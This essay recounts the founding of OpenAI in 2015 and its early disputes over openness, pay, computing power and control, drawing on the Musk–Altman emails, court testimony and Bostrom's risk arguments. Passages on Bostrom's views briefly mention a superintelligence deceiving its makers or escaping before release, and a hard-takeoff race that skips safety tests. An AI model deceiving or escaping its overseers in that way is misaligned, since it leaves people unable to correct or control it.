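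This version is harsher than the earlier ones. In the account by Metz and colleagues, Page predicts a utopia and a competition among minds; he does not say that human extinction would be fine. In a television interview in April 2023, Musk said that OpenAI existed because he used to stay at Page's house and talk about AI safety late into the night, and that "at least my perception was" that Page did not take it seriously enough. Three years later, with more than $150 billion in damages at stake, his account included a single insult and a much more damaging quotation. He may only have been telling the story more vividly, but he was recalling a conversation about eleven years old, and this version suited his case.

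OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, tried to show that Musk wanted to profit from AGI at least as much as the people he was suing, without disputing that AI could be dangerous. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* describes hours of questions implying that Musk's fears seemed to grow whenever somebody else was in charge. Savitt also asked whether anyone except Musk had claimed that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. The judge remarked that it was ironic for Musk to be creating a company in the same field, given the risks his lawyers described.

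Musk's opposition to Page's control of AI is well documented. He tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind in early 2014, which makes it believable that Page was a large part of his motive. But if the insult came in 2015, it probably wasn't the origin of his opposition, because he was already trying to keep AGI away from Page before then.

### Page's side of it

Page has said little in public about the quarrel, so what is known of his opinions comes mainly from Musk, guests at the party and Tegmark. Tegmark is not neutral, because Musk gave his institute $10 million, but he published his account nine years before the trial and takes Page's position seriously. According to the passage Slashdot quotes, Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, and that people should let the best minds win.

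This disagreement is more about values than about machines. Page agreed with Bostrom that minds far greater than ours were possible, and he thought they would matter enormously. One might argue on his behalf that such a mind, if it could think and feel, should not count for less because it runs on silicon, and that people have been wrong before about whose lives matter.

Bostrom would answer with the orthogonality thesis. The mind that wins a competition for resources is the one most able to get them, and it could be a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Nothing guarantees that it would be wise, happy or even conscious. Page's argument works only if "best" means both strongest and most worth having, and nobody seems to have recorded how he would defend that.

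Larry Page almost certainly knew the argument that superintelligence could be dangerous. Musk pressed it on him for years, and Bostrom gave a talk at Google in 2014, the year his book came out. Google had hired Hinton's group and bought DeepMind before *Superintelligence* went on sale, and it kept investing in AI afterward. In 2023 it put $2 billion into Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI because they thought it was becoming too commercial.

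### Zuckerberg, Schmidt and Ng

The other sceptics, who did not share Page's enthusiasm for digital successors, mostly thought the danger was too remote or speculative to weigh against benefits already in sight.

Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a live broadcast from his garden in July 2017. He said AI would help doctors diagnose diseases and make cars safer, and he thought it irresponsible to drum up doomsday scenarios that might slow this down. His point deserves some weight, because if self-driving software prevents fatal crashes, delaying it means more people die, and those deaths are far more certain than anything in Bostrom's argument. But it does not rebut Bostrom's claim, which is about systems much more capable than the ones in cars.

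Facebook had opened its own AI laboratory in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the most outspoken critics of the risk argument. It had also bid against Google for DeepMind. Zuckerberg later adopted superintelligence as a goal, and by 2026 he was promoting "personal superintelligence" as a way to empower individuals. Serious Insights' *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence* contrasts this vision with Gates's warnings from the summer of 2026.

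Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and by then the executive chairman of its parent company, argued in Fortune in June 2016 that new technologies often meet with alarm before they improve people's lives. His co-author was Sebastian Thrun, who had started Google's self-driving car project. They did not object to safety research, and Google's researchers were doing some. Five years later Schmidt invested in Anthropic in the same round as Tallinn and Moskovitz, so its backers included a convinced believer in the danger as well as someone who had urged calm about it.

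Andrew Ng became Baidu's chief scientist in May 2014, and Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on his new Silicon Valley laboratory and the offices around it. In March 2015, Ng said that worrying about evil, superintelligent robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet landed. He thought the talk distracted people from nearer problems, especially job losses. Later that month, Gates recommended Bostrom's book while appearing with Baidu's chief executive at the Boao Forum.

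Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars works only if there will be plenty of warning. Settlers would fill Mars slowly enough for people to notice, but Bostrom's main argument is that the last stretch to superintelligence might take months. Still, Ng knew better than most people what the programs of 2015 could not do, and Altman had cited Ng's ideas a year earlier as grounds for optimism about AGI.

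Baidu was interested before Ng signed his contract. It had offered Hinton and his students $12 million before the auction, and it stayed in the bidding after Microsoft dropped out, when Google was the only other bidder left.

### Belief and spending compared

| Person | Risk text read | Public statement | Lesson taken, or own view | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates | *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* | "Highly recommend" (2015) | The danger is real but probably decades away | No laboratory; his foundation's work on AI for health and education |
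| Patrick Collison | *Superintelligence*, probably | "Excellent" (undated) | Not recorded | None known to follow from the book |
| Ian Hogarth | *Superintelligence* | Notes ending in a recommendation (undated) | A race would push out caution | Dozens of AI start-ups |
| Masayoshi Son | None known | Born to create superintelligence (2024) | A great opportunity | SoftBank's large stake in OpenAI |
| Reid Hoffman | None known | Co-wrote *Superagency* (2025) | AI will empower people | OpenAI, Inflection |
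| Larry Page | None known | Very little; others report his views | Digital minds are the next step and should compete freely | Google: $44 million for Hinton's group, $650 million for DeepMind |
| Mark Zuckerberg | None known | Doomsday talk is irresponsible (2017) | The benefits are nearer than the dangers | Facebook: a laboratory from 2013, a bid for DeepMind |
| Eric Schmidt | None known | New technology often meets alarm (2016) | Fear is premature | Google's, as above; a personal stake in Anthropic |
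| Andrew Ng | None known | Like overpopulation on Mars (2015) | Too remote to work on | Baidu: $300 million planned over five years |

A person marked "None known" may still have read some of this writing. Executives rarely list the books that failed to convince them, so the record overrepresents readers who liked what they read.

Google's purchases, Facebook's laboratory and Baidu's $300 million plan all came before *Superintelligence* was published in July 2014. These companies were responding to Hinton's results in image recognition and to one another's bids. They would have spent the money even if Bostrom had written about something else. Their spending made up most of the large sums invested in AI research at the time.

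Gates accepted the argument as fully as Musk did and praised the same research, but he did not start a lab like OpenAI, though he could have paid for one himself. He never said that a team of his own could win the race or would be more careful than the others. Musk, however, believed that one rival, Page, was careless, an opinion he had formed over years of conversation with him.

The sceptics may therefore have done more than the book to bring about OpenAI. Musk told the court that he had wanted the opposite of Google, which under Page was the largest buyer of AI talent in the world.

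## The founding of OpenAI in 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator (YC) should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". They announced OpenAI on 11 December. Musk sued Altman and the company in 2024, and the lawsuit made much of their correspondence public. The emails show how the two men, who had both publicly praised Bostrom's book, decided to build the technology it warned about.

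### The emails of May and June

Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He believed YC could get many of the fifty or so best researchers. He suggested that some sort of non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, the staff would earn as much as people at a successful start-up, and the laboratory would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation," according to the court copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

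Altman wondered whether AI could be stopped, which implies he thought it might be worth stopping. He did not explain why, and Musk did not ask. Both men had already warned in public that AI could end humanity, so Altman could take the danger as given.

In the email, Altman also went straight from saying that AI couldn't be stopped to proposing to build it first, without considering whether it could be delayed. Bostrom had argued for delaying superintelligence rather than stopping it forever. Someone who is sure that AI can't be stopped may still think that governments could delay it by ten years, and Altman had asked governments to regulate it only a few months earlier.

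On 24 June 2015 Sam Altman sent Elon Musk a plan for an AI laboratory. The laboratory would try to build AGI before anyone else, for the sake of "individual empowerment", which Altman called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" but didn't say what that would involve. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View.

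Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", with five people deciding what that meant when it wasn't obvious. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the released emails, lists the five as Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. The court copy, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, redacts the names of Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz.

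Three of those five people had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in the previous eleven months. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz's foundation supported, was about to add more than $1 million to Musk's safety research programme. Altman may simply have wanted rich people who were interested in AI, but by the summer of 2015 some of the people who fit that description admired Bostrom.

Altman also planned to pay the researchers a competitive salary and give them a share in YC's start-ups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. He expected this to "eliminate some of the conflict". An engineer who gets rich only when a product ships has a reason to ship it early, which the plan would have removed.

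Altman's plan for regulation was less reassuring. He had a letter calling for it, which Musk seems to have been reluctant to sign, and he now wanted to release it only once the laboratory was running. He could then say that "now that we are doing this" he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed, and he suspected more people would support the letter by then. Musk answered, "Agree on all." Altman may have been right that running a laboratory would give him a better hearing, but it would also give him a stake in the rules.

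The compilation has no emails from the next five months. The founders were meeting in person, and Altman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that there were "many dinners that year", including many with Musk. The best-known one, at the Rosewood hotel, was explicitly about AI, but the emails don't record what, if anything, the guests said there about Bostrom or anything else they had read.

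### A legal structure and a billion dollars

By 20 November Altman was calling the project YC AI. He planned to make it a Delaware non-profit with a board of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a well-known deep learning researcher at Google. The three would elect two outsiders. The plan no longer included Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz.

The bylaws would require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. This was the most specific safety measure in the 2015 emails. But it applied only to releases, and Bostrom's main fear was a system that deceived its makers or escaped before anyone decided to release it.

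Musk disliked the structure. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* as evidence that he had questioned the non-profit from the start. He did write that it would probably be better to have an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit". But in the sentence before that, he objected that giving people YC stock along with a non-profit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", so he was complaining at least partly about Altman's pay scheme. OpenAI's summary leaves out that sentence, though the full email appears further down the page.

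Musk and Altman later gave different reasons for choosing a non-profit. Musk testified in 2026 that he was concerned about safety and did not want companies like Google to have sole control of the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Altman told Stratechery that the founders expected to publish research papers and had no product or business model in mind. Both reasons may be true, but Altman's does not depend on a fear of superintelligence.

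On 22 November Greg Brockman, who had been Stripe's chief technology officer, sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Brockman wanted the laboratory to enter the field as a neutral group and to shift the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk liked the draft but said they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested a commitment of $1 billion and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide".

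Musk therefore chose the $1 billion figure by comparison with his competitors. He gave no estimate of what it would cost to build AGI, or to build it safely.

### The week of the launch

Musk took charge of the opening paragraphs on 8 December, reminding Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, the company would spread AI as widely as possible and ensure its power was "not overly concentrated". In a shorter version, Altman wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few".

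The announcement of 11 December dropped both phrases. It said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy Conn posted that day for the Future of Life Institute in *OpenAI Announced* (2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording. "Safely" was the only word in the announcement that put a limit on sharing the technology. The copy now on OpenAI's site ends at "as possible". Slate Star Codex quoted the shorter version on 17 December, so OpenAI may have removed "safely" within a week, unless the blog trimmed the quotation.

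On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone in OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people were "literally cornering" researchers at NIPS, the field's largest conference, which was taking place that week. In response, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Altman confirmed at 12:15 that Sutskever had, little more than an hour before the announcement was due.

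Musk wrote to the new staff that afternoon that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but had right on their side.

None of the released 2015 emails mentions a book. That is weak evidence against influence, because lawyers and litigants chose which emails to release for a dispute over money, control and corporate structure. People who have all read the same book also don't need to mention it. Still, anyone who wants to connect *Superintelligence* to OpenAI has to compare the founders' reasoning with Bostrom's.

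### The founders' reasoning

Altman and Musk never wrote out their case in full. This is a reconstruction from the emails, the launch announcement and what they said in interviews and in court:

| | Premise | Where it comes up | In Bostrom's book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first builder of a very powerful AI could dominate everyone else | Altman's interview at the launch | Yes, as a decisive strategic advantage |
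| 2 | If people build it badly, it could do immense harm | Launch announcement | Yes, as the control problem |
| 3 | Nobody can stop humanity from building it | Altman's email of 25 May | Bostrom considers this, and replies that timing and circumstances still matter |
| 4 | Google may well get there first, and is the wrong builder | The same email; Musk's testimony | No |
| 5 | A new laboratory could beat Google | The same email, on hiring the best researchers | Only as a possibility: a small team might make the final breakthrough |
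| 6 | AI is safer when many people have it | Altman's email of 24 June; the launch interview | No. He wants everyone to share the benefits, which is different from everyone having the technology |
| | *So Altman and Musk should build it first and share it widely* | | No |

Bostrom argued that the first AGI could dominate the world and might be disastrous. If so, it matters a great deal who builds it and how. But those two premises support his own advice, to go slowly and cooperate, at least as well as they support founding a new laboratory. The founders supplied most of the argument for responding to the danger by building AGI.

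The case against Google depended heavily on Musk's view of Larry Page, with whom he had quarrelled over whether machines should replace people. Musk told the court in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports. That is a reasonable worry about any company. But the people building AGI at Google were mostly at DeepMind, whose founders had worried about superintelligence for longer than Musk had and had made Google promise them an ethics board. If a careful builder matters most, it isn't obvious that Google was a bad one. One could answer that DeepMind's founders no longer made the final decisions, because Page owned the company. Nobody makes that argument in the emails, where Altman simply wrote "someone other than Google".

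The hope that sharing AI would make it safe is further from Bostrom's view. Steven Levy, a technology journalist, interviewed Musk and Altman about the launch, and Slate Star Codex quotes several of their answers. Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and that "we think probably many is good". When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it to, but that everyone would be able to use it, "instead of useable by, say, just Google".

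Levy then asked whether they would be empowering Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated this "quite a bit". Altman said that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and he thought many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. The alternative he saw was a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, which nothing could counteract if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

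Spreading AI among many people works as a safeguard if progress is gradual, because thousands of AIs of similar strength might then keep one another in check, as countries and companies do. In a hard takeoff, however, the first system to improve itself would surpass the others within days or weeks, and it would not matter how many people owned a weaker one. Altman himself had written earlier that year that progress might suddenly "go vertical".

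The founders' wish to be first is hard to reconcile with their wish to share, because being first matters most when a short lead is decisive, which is also when sharing helps least. Perhaps they wanted to win so that they could decide whether to share. That is more consistent, but it would make OpenAI, at least for a while, the single powerful builder they feared.

Slate Star Codex also objected that Musk and Altman kept talking about who would use a superintelligence, as if using one would be easy. Bostrom spends much of his book on how hard it would be to control one. If nobody can control a superintelligence, giving everyone a copy only adds more places for it to go wrong. The founders knew about the control problem, and Altman had written about it that spring, but they said little about it when giving their reasons for sharing AI.

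### What they told the public

The announcement was calmer than anything Musk or Altman had written on the subject. OpenAI (2015) explained that deep learning had produced outstanding results in recognising objects, translating languages and understanding speech. It said that AI systems were still narrow, but that in the extreme case they would "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". It added that it was hard to imagine how much such AI could benefit society, or how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly".

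OpenAI said in its announcement that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. It said a non-profit could do this, and that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

The text mentions the danger of building AI badly, but not superintelligence, extinction or Bostrom. That doesn't mean the founders had stopped worrying, because they were writing to recruit, and many leading AI researchers thought Bostrom's ideas were implausible. Yoshua Bengio, one of OpenAI's five advisers, had doubted that machines could keep improving without reaching limits. Researchers who disliked *Superintelligence* could join without having to agree with it, though readers who knew the book would still recognise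 the worry.

OpenAI's founding announcement is only moderately good evidence of the founders' motives, because it shows which of those motives they thought would appeal to researchers. Altman's private emails are better evidence, and in them he wrote more about Google and about being first.

### Brockman's reading group and the researchers who joined

Brockman is the only founder besides Altman and Musk who has described reading about AI risk before he joined. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, he said he had run a reading group at Stripe that met weekly to discuss writings on AI safety available online. He called them "very cool thought experiments" and said the subject was more philosophy than anything else at the time.

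Brockman did not name the writings, and he mentioned neither LessWrong nor Bostrom. The group may well have read LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky started, since it was an obvious place to look for them.

Brockman's interest in AI had begun much earlier, with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Turing suggested building a machine like a child and teaching it with rewards and punishments. Brockman was struck that a machine might solve problems no programmer understood. At Harvard he asked to do AI research, but the language programs his professors showed him relied on hand-written rules, and he gave up. After 2012 he kept seeing news of deep learning. When he asked around, people introduced him to "a bunch of my smartest friends from college", which he took as a strong sign that something was happening.

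By 2015 he had two reasons to leave Stripe for AI. The technology had started to work, and he thought that if he could "help AI go slightly better than it would without me", it would be the best use of his career. The reading group probably strengthened the second reason. He was speaking eleven years later, as president of a company that wants people to trust its work on safety, so he had some motive to stress that reason.

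Patrick Collison of Stripe suggested that Brockman talk to Altman, partly hoping Altman would persuade him to stay at the company. Brockman recalled that three minutes into the conversation, he and Altman found they were both thinking of doing something in AI.

Money tells something about the others. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year each. The day after the launch it added $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counter-offers. They also got stock in YC's start-ups, worth perhaps another $260,000 at the rate Brockman used to convert bonuses into stock. In February 2016 he listed for Musk some of the offers that OpenAI was competing with:

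- Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year.
- DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 in all, and he thought he could easily get $300,000.

Zaremba seems to have given up more than half of what he could have earned, so something other than pay must have attracted him. Schulman probably gave up nothing. Sutskever had a special arrangement, and Google had tried hard to keep him.

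Altman was sure the recruits were "all motivated by the mission". On launch day he told his main donor, who would have liked to hear it, that they were saying DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The laboratory was also an attractive place to work because it was small, free of commercial pressure and full of people the recruits admired, and it promised to let them publish. Sutskever wrote a few weeks later that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting, at least in the short term.

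For most of these researchers, the mission may have meant working openly for the public good, without any particular belief about superintelligence. They had also seen deep learning succeed firsthand, so they didn't need philosophical arguments to convince them that AI would be important.

### What the donors promised and gave

OpenAI's nine funders at its announcement were Altman, Brockman and Musk; the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel; and Amazon's cloud business, the Indian technology company Infosys and YC's research arm. OpenAI said they had together "committed $1 billion" and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

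Journalists soon made the $1 billion pledge sound firmer than it was. On the day OpenAI announced it, Fortune (2015) wrote of "the $1 billion donated". More than ten years later, Bloomberg Government described the pledge as Musk's alone. Musk had privately promised to make up any shortfall, but OpenAI didn't mention this in its announcement.

The non-profit received $133.2 million from its founding to the end of 2021, a little over 13% of the pledge. TechStory attributes the figure to tax filings that the news site TechCrunch examined. It is consistent with *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), which says the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. YC's research arm gave nothing. Altman lent $3.75 million and later forgave the loan.

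Musk has had trouble settling on his own contribution:

| When | Who gave the figure | Amount from Musk |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk, on Twitter | About $100 million |
| May 2023 | Musk, on CNBC | About $50 million |
| May 2023 | TechCrunch, from filings | About $15 million that it could trace to him |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | Less than $45 million |
| April 2026 | Musk, under oath | $38 million |

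Fortune (2023) reported the first of these claims, and The Tribune reported the two from May. The last claim is the most reliable, because he made it under oath and it contradicted his earlier boasts. He added that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that "without me, it would not exist".

Musk's $38 million was less than 4% of the billion and between a quarter and a third of what the non-profit received. In November 2017 he complained that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash, according to Brockman's notes, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Both shares could be right if most of the other money arrived later. Musk also said that people whose names were on the website had given nothing, that he had tried hard to persuade Gates, who "didn't even stop by office", and that Moskovitz had donated but never showed up. Altman had wanted both Gates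 and Moskovitz on the board in 2015.

The announcement set no deadline for the $1 billion, and Musk stopped giving after he fell out with the other founders, so the shortfall isn't quite a broken promise. But the pledge is a poor measure of how much people gave because of their beliefs. The donations OpenAI actually received, spread over six years, came to about a fifth of what Google paid for DeepMind.

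Musk still gave OpenAI nearly four times the $10 million he had promised for safety research in January 2015. In March of that year he had said people should put vastly more effort into safety than into advancing AI. He kept to that rule if OpenAI's work counts mostly as safety, but broke it within nine months if the work counts mostly as building better AI, which the announcement gave as the laboratory's purpose.

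### How much of this came from the book

Altman and Musk are on record as having read *Superintelligence* and feared what it describes, and OpenAI's funding is also documented. We don't know what they would have done if Bostrom had not written the book.

Altman would probably have funded an AI laboratory of some kind anyway. He had asked for AI start-ups in March 2014, before the book came out, and he told Stratechery that at YC he "really wanted to find some AGI efforts to fund", when there were only one or two besides DeepMind. OpenAI began as one of six YC research projects. Asked for his personal motive, he said that working out how to build AGI and make it a force for good would be one of the most exciting and positive things anybody could do. He had been interested in the subject since he was an undergraduate. His remarks suggest that he wanted to build AGI regardless of the book, but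 he made them in 2025, when OpenAI had become a great success.

Musk had tried to keep DeepMind away from Google in early 2014, also before the book. A rival laboratory was the natural next attempt.

The founders' fear is clearer from how they structured the laboratory than from their decision to start it. Someone who only wanted good AI research would have had little reason to give the board a veto over technology that might endanger humanity, or to keep the researchers' wealth from depending on what they built. Altman proposed both measures within a year of recommending Bostrom, but the ideas could also have come from the people who commented on his drafts that spring, such as Dario Amodei.

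Altman recommended Bostrom's book in early 2015 and wrote to Musk in May. The timing also suggests that the book may have given two men with different motives a shared reason to act quickly. Altman wanted to fund AGI and Musk wanted to stop Google, and both could cite Bostrom to argue that the future of humanity might depend on who built AGI first.

That is an inference, and not everyone who had read Bostrom reached the same conclusion as the founders. Scott Alexander, who had told readers of his blog Slate Star Codex to read Bostrom's book, was dismayed to see "a bunch of other people who have read Bostrom" among OpenAI's backers. He thought the plan looked like "an act of desperation" by people who believed less careful teams were already racing ahead.

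## How fear of a rival's success shaped AI companies' plans after 2015

Between 2016 and 2019 OpenAI's leaders had to decide how much research to publish, what to pay staff, who should control the company and how to afford enough computers. They often gave reasons familiar to Bostrom's readers, such as the danger that whoever built AGI first could dominate the world. But OpenAI was also a small laboratory competing with Google for staff, and many of its leaders' decisions made sense either as a response to that danger or as a way to compete.

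### Whether to share the research

Scott Alexander's objection to OpenAI reached Musk about two weeks after Alexander published it on Slate Star Codex. Alexander argued that open research lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first and saves time by skipping the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and offset that advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

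This matters most in a hard takeoff, so Alexander gave reasons to expect one. He wrote that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, and that people then took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He concluded that once a program is about as clever as a cow, making it much cleverer might mostly require adding more simulated neurons. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from accumulated knowledge rather than any large change in people's brains.

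Alexander also asked what the founders were trying to prevent. If a company used AI to build a monopoly, the government could break it up. If AI made a company stronger than the government before anyone could respond, the takeoff would be fast, and sharing would not help. This leaves out the case in which one company gains a commanding lead over several years and the government fails to act.

On 2 January 2016 someone emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and share a link to Alexander's essay. The sender wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. The sender's name is missing from the copy in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Some reports identify the sender as Demis Hassabis, who had worried about safety for years but also had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor.

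Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accepted that in a hard takeoff, if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had a lot of hardware. He therefore expected OpenAI to publish less as it neared its goal. He took the company's name to mean only that everybody would share the benefits of AI once it was built. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup" in agreement.

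OpenAI was three weeks old, and at its launch Altman had promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The founders did share some of their reservations with outsiders. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at Wired, and Musk approved the wording. Brockman wrote that OpenAI would give away its research for now and might later hold back a dangerous technology, but would always give away the benefits.

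Sutskever planned to stay open at first to help with recruitment, and to close up later because he feared a hard takeoff.

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, came to a similar view of the timing. He thought publishing code and research was mostly good in the short term, because it spreads useful tools, but he was more doubtful about the last stretch before superintelligence. He distinguished the control problem from what he called the political problem, which is how to get the people who have a superintelligent machine to use it for the common good. Openness helps with the political problem, because a small group is less likely to keep all the benefits, but it makes the control problem worse by narrowing the gap between competitors.

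Suppose a team has a working superintelligence but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. The team can wait if its nearest rival is two years behind, but if many rivals have the same code, at least one of them will probably go ahead without the controls. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, because only a team with a long lead can use the safe one without being overtaken.

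Bostrom also doubted the founders' hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same public code might share a flaw. Even if they did balance one another, they might not look after people, just as competition among modern humans did little for other human species. He pointed out that able young researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so any laboratory that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to be open.

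He favoured openness about safety methods and a project's goals, and did not recommend general secrecy. Others who worried about AI disagreed about how much to share, as Krakovna observed in *Clopen AI* (August 2016). That disagreement continues, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that developers had no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

By 2018 OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish less. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that January that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google might be helping its rival "for free" by publishing, because Google could copy any advance and run it on far more computers. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that Karpathy was "exactly right". In April, OpenAI wrote in a draft of its Charter, a statement of principles, that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing.

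OpenAI's later secrecy is poor evidence of its motives, because fear of a hard takeoff and fear of Google would both have led it to publish less. Sutskever's email is better evidence, because he gave the safety reason for publishing less when OpenAI had hardly any research that a competitor could copy.

### Musk's 10% estimate

On 19 February 2016 Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it might not pass 50% within two to three years but would probably pass 10%. He gave no calculation, but said this did not sound crazy given DeepMind's resources. The figure was also partly a precaution, since he added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

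He concluded from this that OpenAI had to redouble its efforts to hire the best people and work with "a high sense of urgency". He wanted a significant result within six to nine months, so that leading researchers would notice. He may have been thinking of DeepMind's announcement three weeks earlier that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go.

Sutskever replied more calmly that nobody could build human-level AI yet because researchers lacked several key ideas, including how a program could apply what it learned in one task to another. He also thought OpenAI's programs were doing "pretty badly with language".

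Two days after Musk's estimate, Brockman asked him for advice on pay. OpenAI was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. It wanted to hire Ian Goodfellow, who was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock each year at Google, and Andrew Tulloch, who was getting $800,000 at Facebook. Musk answered, "Let's go higher." Without the best people, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he thought it would be really bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

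That description was hostile but had some basis, since Hassabis did think a single leading project offered the best chance of safe AI.

Ordinary competition explains how much OpenAI had to pay, because Google and Facebook had set the price. It explains less well why Musk cared about winning. As a donor to a non-profit, he owned no shares and would have made no money from beating DeepMind. A 10% chance that a competitor will succeed is not an emergency for most businesses, but it becomes one if success means ruling the world. Musk may also have hated to lose. In a later email he compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he mocked as hopelessly behind SpaceX.

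### The cost of hardware

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly.

OpenAI was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores. Researchers had also recently learned how to run one experiment on hundreds of chips. Before that, Sutskever explained, a company with more computers could run more experiments than a university, but could not run a single large experiment much faster. Now it could, and the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

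In July he asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors, the chips that researchers use to train neural networks, to 5,000. He estimated that Google's Brain team had about 100,000. He also thought that within as little as four years a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, if somebody had found the right algorithm. The expected bill grew quickly:

| Date | Who | How much money |
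|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Less than $10 billion in hardware to build AGI |
| August 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever, as a colleague summarised their wishes | $200 million to $1 billion in a first round of fundraising |
| December 2018 | Musk | "Billions per year immediately or forget it" |
| March 2019 | OpenAI, in a draft announcement | "Many billions" in the coming years |

OpenAI's experience with Dota explains most of this. A company unconcerned about superintelligence would have needed the same chips to get the same results. The risk argument appears in Sutskever's description of what the money was for. With enough of it, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". That would be worth billions to a non-profit only if the first AGI shapes what comes after it, as Bostrom had argued.

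### Who would control AGI

By the summer of 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise money, but they could not agree on who would control it. Musk wanted to own between 50% and 60% of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly, leaving him with a quarter of the votes on a board of sixteen.

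Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the two sides, reported in August that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI.

On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and said it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

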